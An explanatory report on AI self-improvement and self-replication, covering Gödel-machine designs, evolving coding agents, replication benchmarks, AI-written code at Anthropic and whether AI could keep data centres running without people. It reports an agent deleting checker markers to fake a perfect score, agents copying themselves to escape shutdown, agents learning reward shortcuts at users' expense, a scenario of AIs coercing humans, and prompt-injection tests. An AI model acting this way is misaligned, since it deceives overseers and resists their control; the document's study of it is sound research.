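| 10% every time | 2.6 times the start | 117 times the start | Doubles about every seven rounds |

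The middle row shows that shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. They have to shrink fast enough.

The length of each round of improvement matters as much as the size of the gain. Suppose every round brings a 10 per cent gain and the first takes a month. If all rounds take a month, growth is exponential. If each round takes 10 per cent longer than the last, because the easy improvements have gone, the system gains a tenth of its starting level every month, so it doubles after ten months and triples after twenty. If a system that is 10 per cent better also finishes the next round in 1/1.1 of the time, all the rounds, however many, fit into eleven months. This last case corresponds most closely to Good's intelligence explosion, though no physical system could follow that curve for long.

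A system can improve itself recursively even as its rate of improvement falls. The rate rises only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than the growing difficulty of the search slows it down. Testing for this requires measuring several rounds of improvement, including how long each one took, rather than a single large gain.

### Proof before every change

A machine that rewrites its own code can make itself worse and may then be unable to undo the damage. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict safeguard, a theoretical design he called the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel.

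1. People give the machine a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program and its surroundings.
2. One part of the program does the machine's ordinary work while another part searches through possible proofs.
3. The search looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program alone and continuing to search.
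4. If it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

The comparison in the third step prevents the machine from accepting a small improvement that would block a larger one. The machine checks its own proofs, but people choose the measure and the axioms, and if the axioms misdescribe the world, a proof does not guarantee a real improvement.

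Some rewrites are easy to prove to be improvements. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time could instead use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which gives the same answers with less work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives a more typical case. A tool that runs tests would probably help an AI system that writes software, but it could also confuse the system, depending on the task and on how the system's language model was trained. No known axioms describe a language model well enough to prove whether the tool would help.

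The search for proofs is another obstacle, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If each step has ten options, there are a million possible six-step proofs and 10⁵⁰ possible fifty-step proofs. A machine that replaces its proof searcher also cannot prove that everything the new searcher proves will be true, if the new searcher reasons as powerfully as the machine itself. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency. The machine might still prove a narrower claim about a particular rewrite.

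According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the idea could not feasibly be implemented until powerful language models arrived. The systems that followed also rewrite themselves, but without the proofs.

### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine works on coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. A coding agent is software, so it can edit its own code. The process starts with an archive containing one agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

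1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that have high scores and few working offspring, but any agent has some chance.
2. The system uses the parent's test results to propose a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents went on to 200 tasks.
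5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

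In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes and progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents were better at improving agents as well as at fixing faults. In another, the system kept only the latest agent, and a bad change held back all the agents after it. The best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two drops in score, so, as in Avida, better designs sometimes descended from worse ones.

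Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the original agent solved 19 per cent of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. Gains transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting level, while the one that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent at the start.

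Much of the system was fixed, including the language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. People also chose the tests, assuming that an agent that is better at coding tasks is better at modifying itself. An agent can also raise its score by defeating the check instead of improving. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the work, reported that in a side experiment on false claims about using tools, one agent removed the markers that the checking program looked for and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

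The main benchmark has since lost much of its standing. OpenAI had published the Verified set after people screened out unsolvable tasks. In February 2026 it released an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and the training data of leading models had included some of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The rise from 20 to 50 per cent is still meaningful, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same kind of task. But a self-improving system that relied on those tests would have discarded some correct changes.

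### Changing the improver and the judge

An agent's score does not show how good its descendants will be. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, with identifying this mismatch. The machine evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 30 of 80, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants 46 of 80. A scores higher, but its clade solves 39 per cent of tasks and B's solves 56 per cent, so B is the more promising parent. A clade's score comes closer than an agent's own score to measuring whether agents are getting better at improving, although people still choose the tasks.

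Later systems have higher reported scores, but comparing them is risky. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7 and 78.3 per cent on a 60-task version of SWE-bench Verified, but the systems used different language models. It also describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, to guard against agents that overfit to the test.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different weakness. People had written the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for proposing new features, and it suited coding. An agent that became better at writing poems would not become better at editing its own code. A hyperagent contains both the part that does the task and the part that changes the agent, and it can rewrite either.

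On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their score at predicting which scientific papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 71 per cent. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59 per cent, but the difference between the two final scores was not statistically significant. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from correcting this.

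The experiment also directly tested whether hyperagents had become better at improving agents. The researchers took the change-making part of hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze it, and gave it 50 rounds to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It produced large gains, while the original change-making part and agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost none. This is the fair comparison that the fourth kind of change requires, and the result is good evidence that something general had improved. But here too the first agent scored 0 for using the wrong format, so some of the measured skill may be skill at fixing formats. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, which would be hard to detect anyway with scores that cannot exceed 100 per cent.

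The judge can change as well. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let AI reviewers evolve alongside the agents whose work they grade. If the two could drift together, they might end up agreeing on bad work, so the system divides the search into periods:

1. During each period, one reviewer stays fixed and grades all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, rival reviewers evolve, and the system tests them on examples with known answers, such as code changes that people have accepted or rejected.
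3. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it does better on those examples.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

The reviewers' standards can therefore become stricter, but people's past judgements still anchor them. Letting the standards change helped most where no ready-made test existed. 40.5 per cent of AI-written papers were accepted, compared with 21.8 per cent under fixed reviewers, although the panel that accepted them was also made up of AI systems.

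On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, the evolved agent passed 82.1 per cent of tasks that the search had never used, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort. An agent from a search with a fixed evaluator passed 75 per cent, and that search had stopped finding better agents while the other continued to improve. Levelling off under a fixed standard recalls Avida's finite list of rewards. The advantage was smaller at high reasoning effort, where the evolved agent passed 85.7 per cent, the agent from the fixed-evaluator search 82.1, and GPT-6 Astra in a simple standard program 83.

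## Current AI systems

A coding agent that can edit its own program can also copy it. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether AI systems can set up working copies of themselves, and AI companies have begun to report how much of their own development work AI does. The copying tests are hard to compare because the researchers differed widely in what they counted as a copy and in how much of the work they did in advance.

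### Copying on one machine

An AI agent has two parts, a language model and a scaffold. The model's weights are stored in very large files. The scaffold is a much smaller program that carries out the commands the model writes and passes the results back to it. A complete copy of the agent needs both parts to be running.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two agents at Fudan University in Shanghai. One used Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model has about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The researchers left out models such as OpenAI's o1, which outsiders can use only through the company's servers. An agent based on o1 could copy its scaffold, but the copy would stop working if OpenAI switched the model off.

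Each agent had ten attempts. It began in a folder containing its own weights and code, could run commands on the computer, and was instructed to create a running copy of itself there. An attempt succeeded if the computer ended up running a second model and scaffold that did not depend on the first. The Qwen agent succeeded nine times and the Llama agent five times.

Three attempts failed because the Llama agent never found a way to copy itself. For example, it did not account for the need to start a second model. Another attempt failed when an agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a suspected conflict with the copy.

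Pan and colleagues also told the agents to pass the instruction on, so that the copy would make a copy too. They report complete successes with both models. These runs matter more than the headline rates because self-reproduction requires a copy that can also copy itself, and most later tests have not checked for this.

In another experiment, an agent copied itself before a shutdown, and the copy survived. The researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and instructed the agent to replicate first, so the result is not evidence that the agent would have tried to survive without that instruction.

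### Copying to a second machine

A few months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models and a second machine. The machines were containers, which are walled-off parts of one computer that behave like separate computers. The agent had to request the second machine, transfer its files, install the necessary software, and start the model and the scaffold.

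People had prepared much of this. The agent's folder contained its weights, its code, and scripts for starting the model, and its instructions included the login details for the service that supplied the second machine. But the researchers gave it no procedure to follow and left some necessary software off the folder's software list, so the agent had to notice what was missing and install it. Larger models had two hours to complete the task, and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

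Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the best two succeeded seven times each. No system that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, succeeded, so general ability mattered. Size mattered less than one might expect, since a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in three of its ten attempts.

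Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 90 per cent. A system that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded might do so with more attempts. The number of successful systems is also slightly uncertain, because one passage in the paper gives it as nine instead of eleven.

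To check a copy, the researchers sent it a greeting. A reply showed that both programs were running, but not that the copy could make another copy. Many copies probably could have done so, since they had the same weights as the original. However, the original had seven GPUs and the copy had only one.

OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their models could complete few of the steps needed for self-replication. Pan and colleagues argue that those companies used scaffolds that did not bring out the models' full abilities. Their own scaffold made the model explain the situation, identify what was missing and plan three steps ahead before each action. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides independent evidence that scaffolds matter, finding that in late 2024 the best ones raised average success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 per cent. But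 the companies had also set different tasks. OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet, and Google's a machine from a commercial cloud service, so the results contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

Pan and colleagues also describe agents that copied themselves without being instructed to. While working on something else, such an agent came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself so that it could continue towards its long-term goal. The researchers had designed the scenario to see whether this would happen. The result is stronger evidence of an inclination to self-copy than the earlier shutdown experiment, but it does not show how often agents would copy themselves in ordinary use.

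### The skills needed on the open internet

To copy itself outside a laboratory, an AI agent would have to get access to another machine on its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, therefore developed RepliBench, 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. They fall into four groups: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. In one task, the agent tries to buy computing power from a cloud company.

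*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations in 2025. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts would score above 50 per cent.

The UK AI Security Institute later published the trend in success rates for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but had more trouble setting up copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines the copies ran on.

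A model that scores well on separate skills may not be able to combine them. If a model succeeded at each of four stages 60 per cent of the time, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. The real figure could be higher because an agent can retry, or lower because somebody may notice the agent. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to.

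AISI's definition of self-replication also requires that a model copy itself without an explicit prompt, whereas RepliBench measures what models can do when given the task. AISI reported no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The Fudan agents did copy themselves unprompted, but they had a long-term goal that was under threat, so their copying may not count as spontaneous in AISI's sense.

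In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that some models could complete the whole process in a controlled test, including on computers that nobody had given them access to.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced the role of self-replication in their safety rules. OpenAI once listed it among the critical risks. According to Air and colleagues, the company now treats it as a research subject that does not delay a release. Anthropic has removed it from the list of abilities that trigger stricter safeguards.

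### Looser kinds of copy

Some later tests have high success rates partly because their criteria for a copy are weaker. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tests eight models on five tasks. In the first task, the agent copies its own code within a folder, and in the last, it copies its code into a neighbouring container. The three tasks in between involve starting programs and keeping them running, and an agent can pass at least two of these with a harmless program unrelated to itself.

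The models passed 26 of the 40 tests, or 65 per cent. But each container had only about one gigabyte of disk space, and the weights of even a 14-billion-parameter model take up about 28 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. In addition, several of the models run only on their owners' servers. The agents could therefore have copied their scaffolds but not their models.

The benchmark's overall score is hard to interpret, and the number of tasks passed is a better guide to what the models could do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five and came last. Raizada and colleagues explain that the score rewards speed, economy and few detectable events. It also gives failed attempts up to half credit for partial progress, so a quick failure can outscore a slow success. The benchmark then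 combines the five task scores using a geometric mean, so one very low score has a large effect. For example, four scores of 60 and one of 1 have an average of about 48 but a geometric mean of about 26.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) starts from a stricter definition, which requires an agent to copy its weights, code and working environment to other machines without human supervision. However, the paper's latest experiment measured something easier. The agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers whose software can start and stop many instances of the same program. Its instructions were to keep the service available and to take "appropriate measures" if the number of instances fell. An automatic process then kept reducing that number.

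Starting one more instance counted as replication, but to complete the task the agent also had to set up a separate service that the automatic process would leave alone. Six of the 21 model variants started a new instance in every attempt. Only seven set up a separate service in any attempt, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70 per cent of attempts. All 21 variants dated from mid-2025 or earlier, although the researchers tested newer models for other risks.

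Qwen2.5 72B, which had copied itself nine times out of ten at Fudan, never completed this task. In one run it raised the number of instances to nine and, when the number fell, raised it to nine again. It could follow a direct instruction to replicate, but this task required detecting that one way of making copies would not work and choosing another.

The new instances probably did not meet the researchers' own definition of replicas. A single command made the cluster's software fetch a stored package and start it. The weights of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini stay on their companies' servers, so for those models the package can have contained only a program that calls the model remotely. A human operator of any website would also start more instances when some have stopped. The experiment is more useful as a test of restraint than of replication. Gemini 2.5 Flash went above three instances in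 80 per cent of attempts but set up a separate service in only 20 per cent.

| Evaluation | What counted as a copy | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | A second model and scaffold running on the same machine | Machine, weights, code, instruction to replicate | 9 and 5 successes in 10 attempts |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | A model and scaffold on a second machine that answered a greeting | Both machines, login details, weights, code, start-up scripts, instruction to replicate | 11 of 32 systems succeeded; best rate 70% |
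| RepliBench, 2025 | No complete copy; 20 separate evaluations | Simplified tasks in controlled surroundings | From under 5% to over 60% on 11 evaluations |
| Raizada and colleagues, 2025 | Copied code, or in some tasks any running program | Containers, code, instructions | 26 of 40 tests passed |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | A new instance of a service | Cluster, its software, a stored package, instruction to keep the service running | Best rate 70% for a separate service |

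### Who does the copying

The computer in the 2025 Fudan experiment had eight GPUs. Seven ran the original agent and one ran the copy. Successful copying produced a second agent but no new GPUs. The operating system duplicated the weights as it would any other file, and the copy ran on a GPU that people had designed, built, installed and connected to the mains.

On this view, the agent resembles the photocopied page, whose surroundings do all the copying. Pan and colleagues reject the comparison with simple copying because the agent has to find out what it consists of, decide what to transfer and get the result to run. In one successful attempt, an agent began with a three-part plan, and the last part was little more than an instruction to replicate itself inside the new machine. It found the script that starts its model only after exploring its own files. The successful plans contained about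 30 items on average.

This planning contributed more when the job was less predictable. The researchers wrote a five-step procedure for copying the system by hand. A short script could carry out those steps, so on a fully prepared machine the agent does little that a script could not. But a script stops at the first missing piece of software unless its author foresaw the problem, while several agents identified missing software and installed it. In Ashby's terms, the agent has a greater variety of responses. Tests with unexpected faults are therefore better evidence that the agent directs the copying than tests on fully prepared machines.

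In the earlier OpenAI and Google tests, the agent had to install a small model from another company, Mistral, instead of itself. Both tasks involve much the same work, which suggests that the tests measure a general skill at installing software. An agent reproduces only if it installs a copy of its own weights and scaffold, as in the Fudan experiments. An agent that calls a model on a company's server cannot do this unless it obtains the model's weights.

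An agent of this kind therefore directs its own copying, as Langton required, and the copy may be able to do the same. The agent copies its files directly, so the copy inherits any damage in them. It reproduces only software. Its supply closure for hardware is zero, because every processor, disk and cable comes from outside, and it plays a much smaller part in the physical process than the Cornell robot, which stacked its cubes.

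Like bacteria, AI agents rely on their surroundings to reproduce, but people have to make the computers that agents run on, and this would soon limit a growing population. If a thousand suitable machines were available, each could run one copy, and the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 512 in nine days and the machines would run out on the tenth. Further growth would then depend on people building more computers. A limited number of copies could still do serious harm, so this dependence on people matters more for judging how independent the agents are than how dangerous they are.

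### Writing the next model's code

Copying a model does not change it, but AI companies also use their models to help develop better ones. Fortune (2026), citing figures published by Anthropic, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

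HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. All these numbers come from Anthropic, which acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, since a long program may do no more than a short one.

Claude's share of the code can rise from almost nothing to 80 per cent without any engineer writing less. If output per engineer rose from 1 to 8 and Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, engineers wrote the other 1.6, which is more than they wrote before. This may not be literally true, because the output figure is for the typical engineer and the 80 per cent is for the whole company.

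Nor does eight times as much code make research eight times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the limiting step at Anthropic, which the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law. According to this law, if a share *s* of a job becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

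Suppose writing code takes 60 per cent of the time needed to develop a model, and review, discussion and waiting for experiments take the other 40. If writing code becomes eight times as fast, development takes 0.4 + 0.075 = 0.475 of the original time, which makes it only about 2.1 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, development would be only 2.5 times as fast. These shares are illustrative, but they show why measuring the whole process is more informative than measuring code.

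### Evidence from research tasks

Writing code is only part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic rightly calls this skill a prerequisite for original research, but in these tasks somebody else has already chosen the question, designed the experiment and written the code.

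Anthropic also cites METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, can complete tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours or more, which is close to the limit of what its tests could measure. The measure requires the model to succeed only half the time. It does not show that the model can work unattended for 16 hours or complete such tasks reliably.

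The UK AI Security Institute provides older evidence from outside the companies. It reports that in late 2023 the best models completed under 5 per cent of its software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they completed over 40 per cent. These were well-defined engineering tasks, so the results are stronger evidence that AI can do much of the coding than that it can choose what to investigate.

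### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved agents by testing each change to their code. Agents can also change themselves without such a test, and the result may be good or bad. OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, keeps an agent's basic instructions in a text file that the agent can edit. Liu and colleagues let such agents read Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, and some models, especially MiniMax-M2.1, rewrote their instructions, while others left them unchanged.

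The researchers then gave four models the instructions that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten. They tested each model on 30 web pages containing hidden commands, such as commands to reveal passwords. The attacks succeeded 35 times out of 120 with the original instructions and 24 times with the rewritten ones. All four models did at least slightly better.

The result for MiniMax-M2.1 itself counts as self-improvement under the definition, since the agent made the change and its performance on a stated measure rose. But successful attacks fell only from one to none, which could easily be chance. The cause was also largely outside the agent. Liu and colleagues found an unusual amount of security discussion on the forum, which they attribute to human influence on what appeared there. A forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect.

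Other experiments by Liu and colleagues show that a change can raise a score and still be harmful. Agents that stored their past experience and used it in later tasks often picked up shortcuts that had earned high rewards, at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. Safety reminders helped in some cases, but much of the problem remained.

### Whether the improvement feeds itself

Anthropic's figures make recursive self-improvement plausible, because Claude writes code that the company uses to develop later versions of Claude. They do not establish it, because they leave out how much time, labour and computing power each new model required for a comparable gain in ability. Claude could write more code, or a larger share of it, even if progress stayed steady, or slowed because the problems were becoming harder.

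HotHardware reports Anthropic's view that AI does not yet build itself and that this outcome is not inevitable. According to The Decoder, the company describes three possible futures: progress could stall, AI could keep making research more efficient while people decide its direction, or AI could take over its own development completely. Anthropic places itself on the second path.

The system that improves Claude today includes Anthropic's staff and computers as well as Claude itself, whose contribution may still be large. If Claude's share of the work keeps growing, the pace of improvement will depend on which of the remaining human jobs limit it, as review does now.

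In the table, "yes" means current systems can do the whole job once people have provided working computers and an instruction, though they may not succeed every time. "With help" means people also do part of the job or simplify it.

| Job | Can present AI systems do it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start another instance of a program when some have stopped | Yes | Most of the 21 variants on the cluster did so at least once |
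| Copy an open-weight model and its scaffold to an available machine | Yes, but often unreliably | 11 of 32 systems in 2025, with success rates of up to 70% |
| Change their own scaffold and score higher on a test | Yes, on measures that people choose | The Darwin Gödel Machine and later systems |
| Obtain computing power and keep copies running on the internet | With help | Rising scores on RepliBench, but on simplified tasks |
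| Write the software for the next model | With help | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, by its own account; people review it |
| Decide the direction of AI research | With help | Anthropic reports that people keep control |
| Keep improving at an increasing rate without people | Not shown | No measurement covers successive rounds of the whole process |
| Repair or replace the hardware they run on | No | People supplied and maintained the computers in all the copying tests |
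| Make the chips and machines for their copies | No | Copies run on hardware that already exists |

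## Whether AI could keep its own infrastructure running without people

AI agents that copy themselves still run on computers that people make and power. Cotra's criterion for self-sufficient AI is that the copying could continue indefinitely if every human died. To meet it, machines would have to take over making and powering the computers. She described what this would involve in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

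### What the criterion requires

At first the AIs could multiply without new hardware by making their programs more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Cotra expects these efficiency gains to run out. The AIs would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power stations for the chips, while repairing everything they already had. Over centuries they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

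Cotra's test requires the AI population to keep growing until it nears physical limits, which is stricter than requiring that it not need people. A fixed number of AIs that replaced their worn-out hardware for a thousand years without human help would still fail.

Cotra compares her milestone with a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to Coinlive, Buterin would call an AI AGI if, given robot bodies, it could carry on civilization by itself after all humans vanished. Cotra also requires the robots to exist already, so an AI with the ability but not the robots might meet his definition but not hers. She doubts that the gap between meeting the two would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which is lightly regulated, keen on new technology, and able to buy suppliers that automate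 too slowly.

Cotra also describes weaker versions of the milestone, based on how many people a given population of AIs still needs and how skilled those people must be. In her debate with Lee, she guesses that AIs today would need tens of millions of people. Skill matters as much as number, since ten thousand chip engineers would be harder to replace than ten thousand people who carry boxes as instructed through an earpiece. She thinks these versions may be more useful to policymakers, because AIs that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them, and so take control well before they could survive alone.

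Lee thinks a society in which AI made all the decisions and people followed its instructions might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he believes it would need tens of millions of people, and he doubts Cotra's suggestion that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Much of the remaining work is scattered, so even if a robot does 99 per cent of the job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

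Suppose industry has 100,000 mines, substations, factories and depots, and each needs one person on call day and night, which takes a rota of four. That requires 400,000 people, even if each works only a few minutes a day. This is far more than Cotra's figure of thousands, but far fewer than Lee's tens of millions.

### How long the computers would last

If everybody died, both data centres and the electricity companies that supply them would lose their staff. Once the mains failed, a data centre with only diesel backup would stop within about three days, when its fuel ran out. Solar panels and larger batteries could delay the shutdown until they wore out.

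If power and cooling continued, processor failures would limit how long the infrastructure could run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports failure data from a repeated training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and hardware caused 78 per cent of them. If every hardware interruption put a server out of use for good, the cluster would lose about 0.18 per cent of its remaining servers a day, and half of them in about 13 months.

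Many failures do less damage than that. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults without replacing hardware, cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs, which found that restarting the training programs could resolve 73 per cent. The table applies the higher figure to Meta's interruptions and adds the IBM failure rates cited in *ReviveMoE*.

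| Assumption | Half the machines have gone after |
|---|---|
| Every hardware interruption at Meta's rate removes a server | 13 months |
| Restarting clears 73% of Meta's interruptions, and the rest each remove a server | 37 months |
| 5% of machines fail each month (IBM's higher rate) and none return | 14 months |
| 2% fail each month (IBM's lower rate) and none return | 34 months |

These estimates may still be too pessimistic. Software can reset a GPU or reboot a machine, and Lablup lists restarts, resets and reboots as the remedies for all seven GPU error codes it classifies. The same machines also tend to fail repeatedly. Three of Lablup's 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times a job ran without a particular machine. At Meta, 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors came from seven servers, so removing those servers early would have prevented most of these interruptions.

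Failures can greatly outnumber dead machines. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, about four per GPU. ByteDance still spent 97 per cent of the time on effective training, so few of those failures can have destroyed a GPU.

However, people maintained all these clusters. At Meta, cooling caused only 2 of 678 interruptions, but it might cause more if nobody had serviced the cooling system for five years. Some faults are also hard to find. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their software identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of cases. But numerical errors often took people hours or days to investigate. AI could probably take over this diagnostic work sooner than the physical repairs, because it consists mainly of running tests and comparing the results.

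At the most pessimistic rate in the table, 1,000 servers would shrink to about 40 after five years. Those could still run copies of a model, though their GPUs would be nearing the end of the five to seven years that AI Impacts expects a GPU to last. Training is more demanding because the usual method needs every GPU to work at once. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups so that a failure stops only one group. At about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent.

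An unattended data centre would probably decline over several years if it still had power and cooling, but it would stop within days without them. Keeping the power stations running would therefore be more urgent for the AIs than making new chips.

### Robots that repair data centres

Researchers at Microsoft have adapted the levels used for self-driving cars to data-centre maintenance. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, propose five levels:

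| Level | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All repairs |
| 1 | Help with repairs | Operate the devices |
| 2 | Perform particular tasks | Supervise, or control the robot remotely |
| 3 | Complete whole tasks | Provide limited supervision |
| 4 | Perform every repair | Need not supervise or enter the halls |

Their robots work on network links that carry data as light. At each end of such a link is a transceiver, a plug-in device that converts between electrical signals and light. When a link fails, a technician usually works through these steps until it recovers:

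1. Unplug the transceiver, wait a few seconds and plug it in again.
2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre.
3. Replace the transceivers, then the cable if necessary, which usually means laying new fibre beside and above the racks.
4. Replace the network card or switch.

The 2024 prototypes could do the first two steps. One robot unplugs a transceiver and hands it to another, which inspects and cleans it. The second robot inspects eight fibre cores in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person can. If the cleaning fails, it requests human help. Microsoft Research now lists fibre installation among its robots' tasks.

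Hong and colleagues expected a data centre that did all its own maintenance to be many years away. Even a Level 4 data centre could not maintain itself indefinitely, because Level 4 covers repairs inside the building but not making replacement parts or robots.

More recently, Meta has spent about a year testing two dual-arm robots on cable work in Iowa, under human supervision, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. It is also testing a robot arm on a lift in Ohio for jobs such as reseating components. Meta already uses a simpler device, a mechanical finger that presses power buttons. A remote operator controls when it presses, according to Bai (2026), *Meta prova i robot nei data center*. These machines seem to be at about Level 2.

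The most quoted figure from the trials, 80 per cent, is weak evidence because it is one anonymous person's guess, and reports differ on what it refers to. Bai reports that a technician expected robots to take over up to 80 per cent of some people's workload if the trials succeeded, whereas TechRadar quotes an employee's warning that they could replace 80 per cent of the jobs. The robots also had more basic problems. Workers complained to reporters that the robots spent too long charging, and tbreak notes that an inspection robot's camera could not tell red status lights from green ones.

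Data centres already employ few people for their size. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an estimate of 15 to 300 workers for a typical AI data centre. If robots did 80 per cent of the work at a site with 300 workers, the remaining work would still occupy 60 people and would probably include the most awkward repairs.

The robots would need repairs too. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers this problem for data centres in space, where a technician cannot easily visit. It proposes that mobile robots bring parts to fixed arms and that the arms repair the mobile robots, with at least one complete spare robot, or the equivalent in modules, for each service area. If each of four robots works 95 per cent of the time and any two are enough for critical repairs, the chance that at least two are working is

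1 − (0.05⁴ + 4 × 0.95 × 0.05³) ≈ 0.9995.

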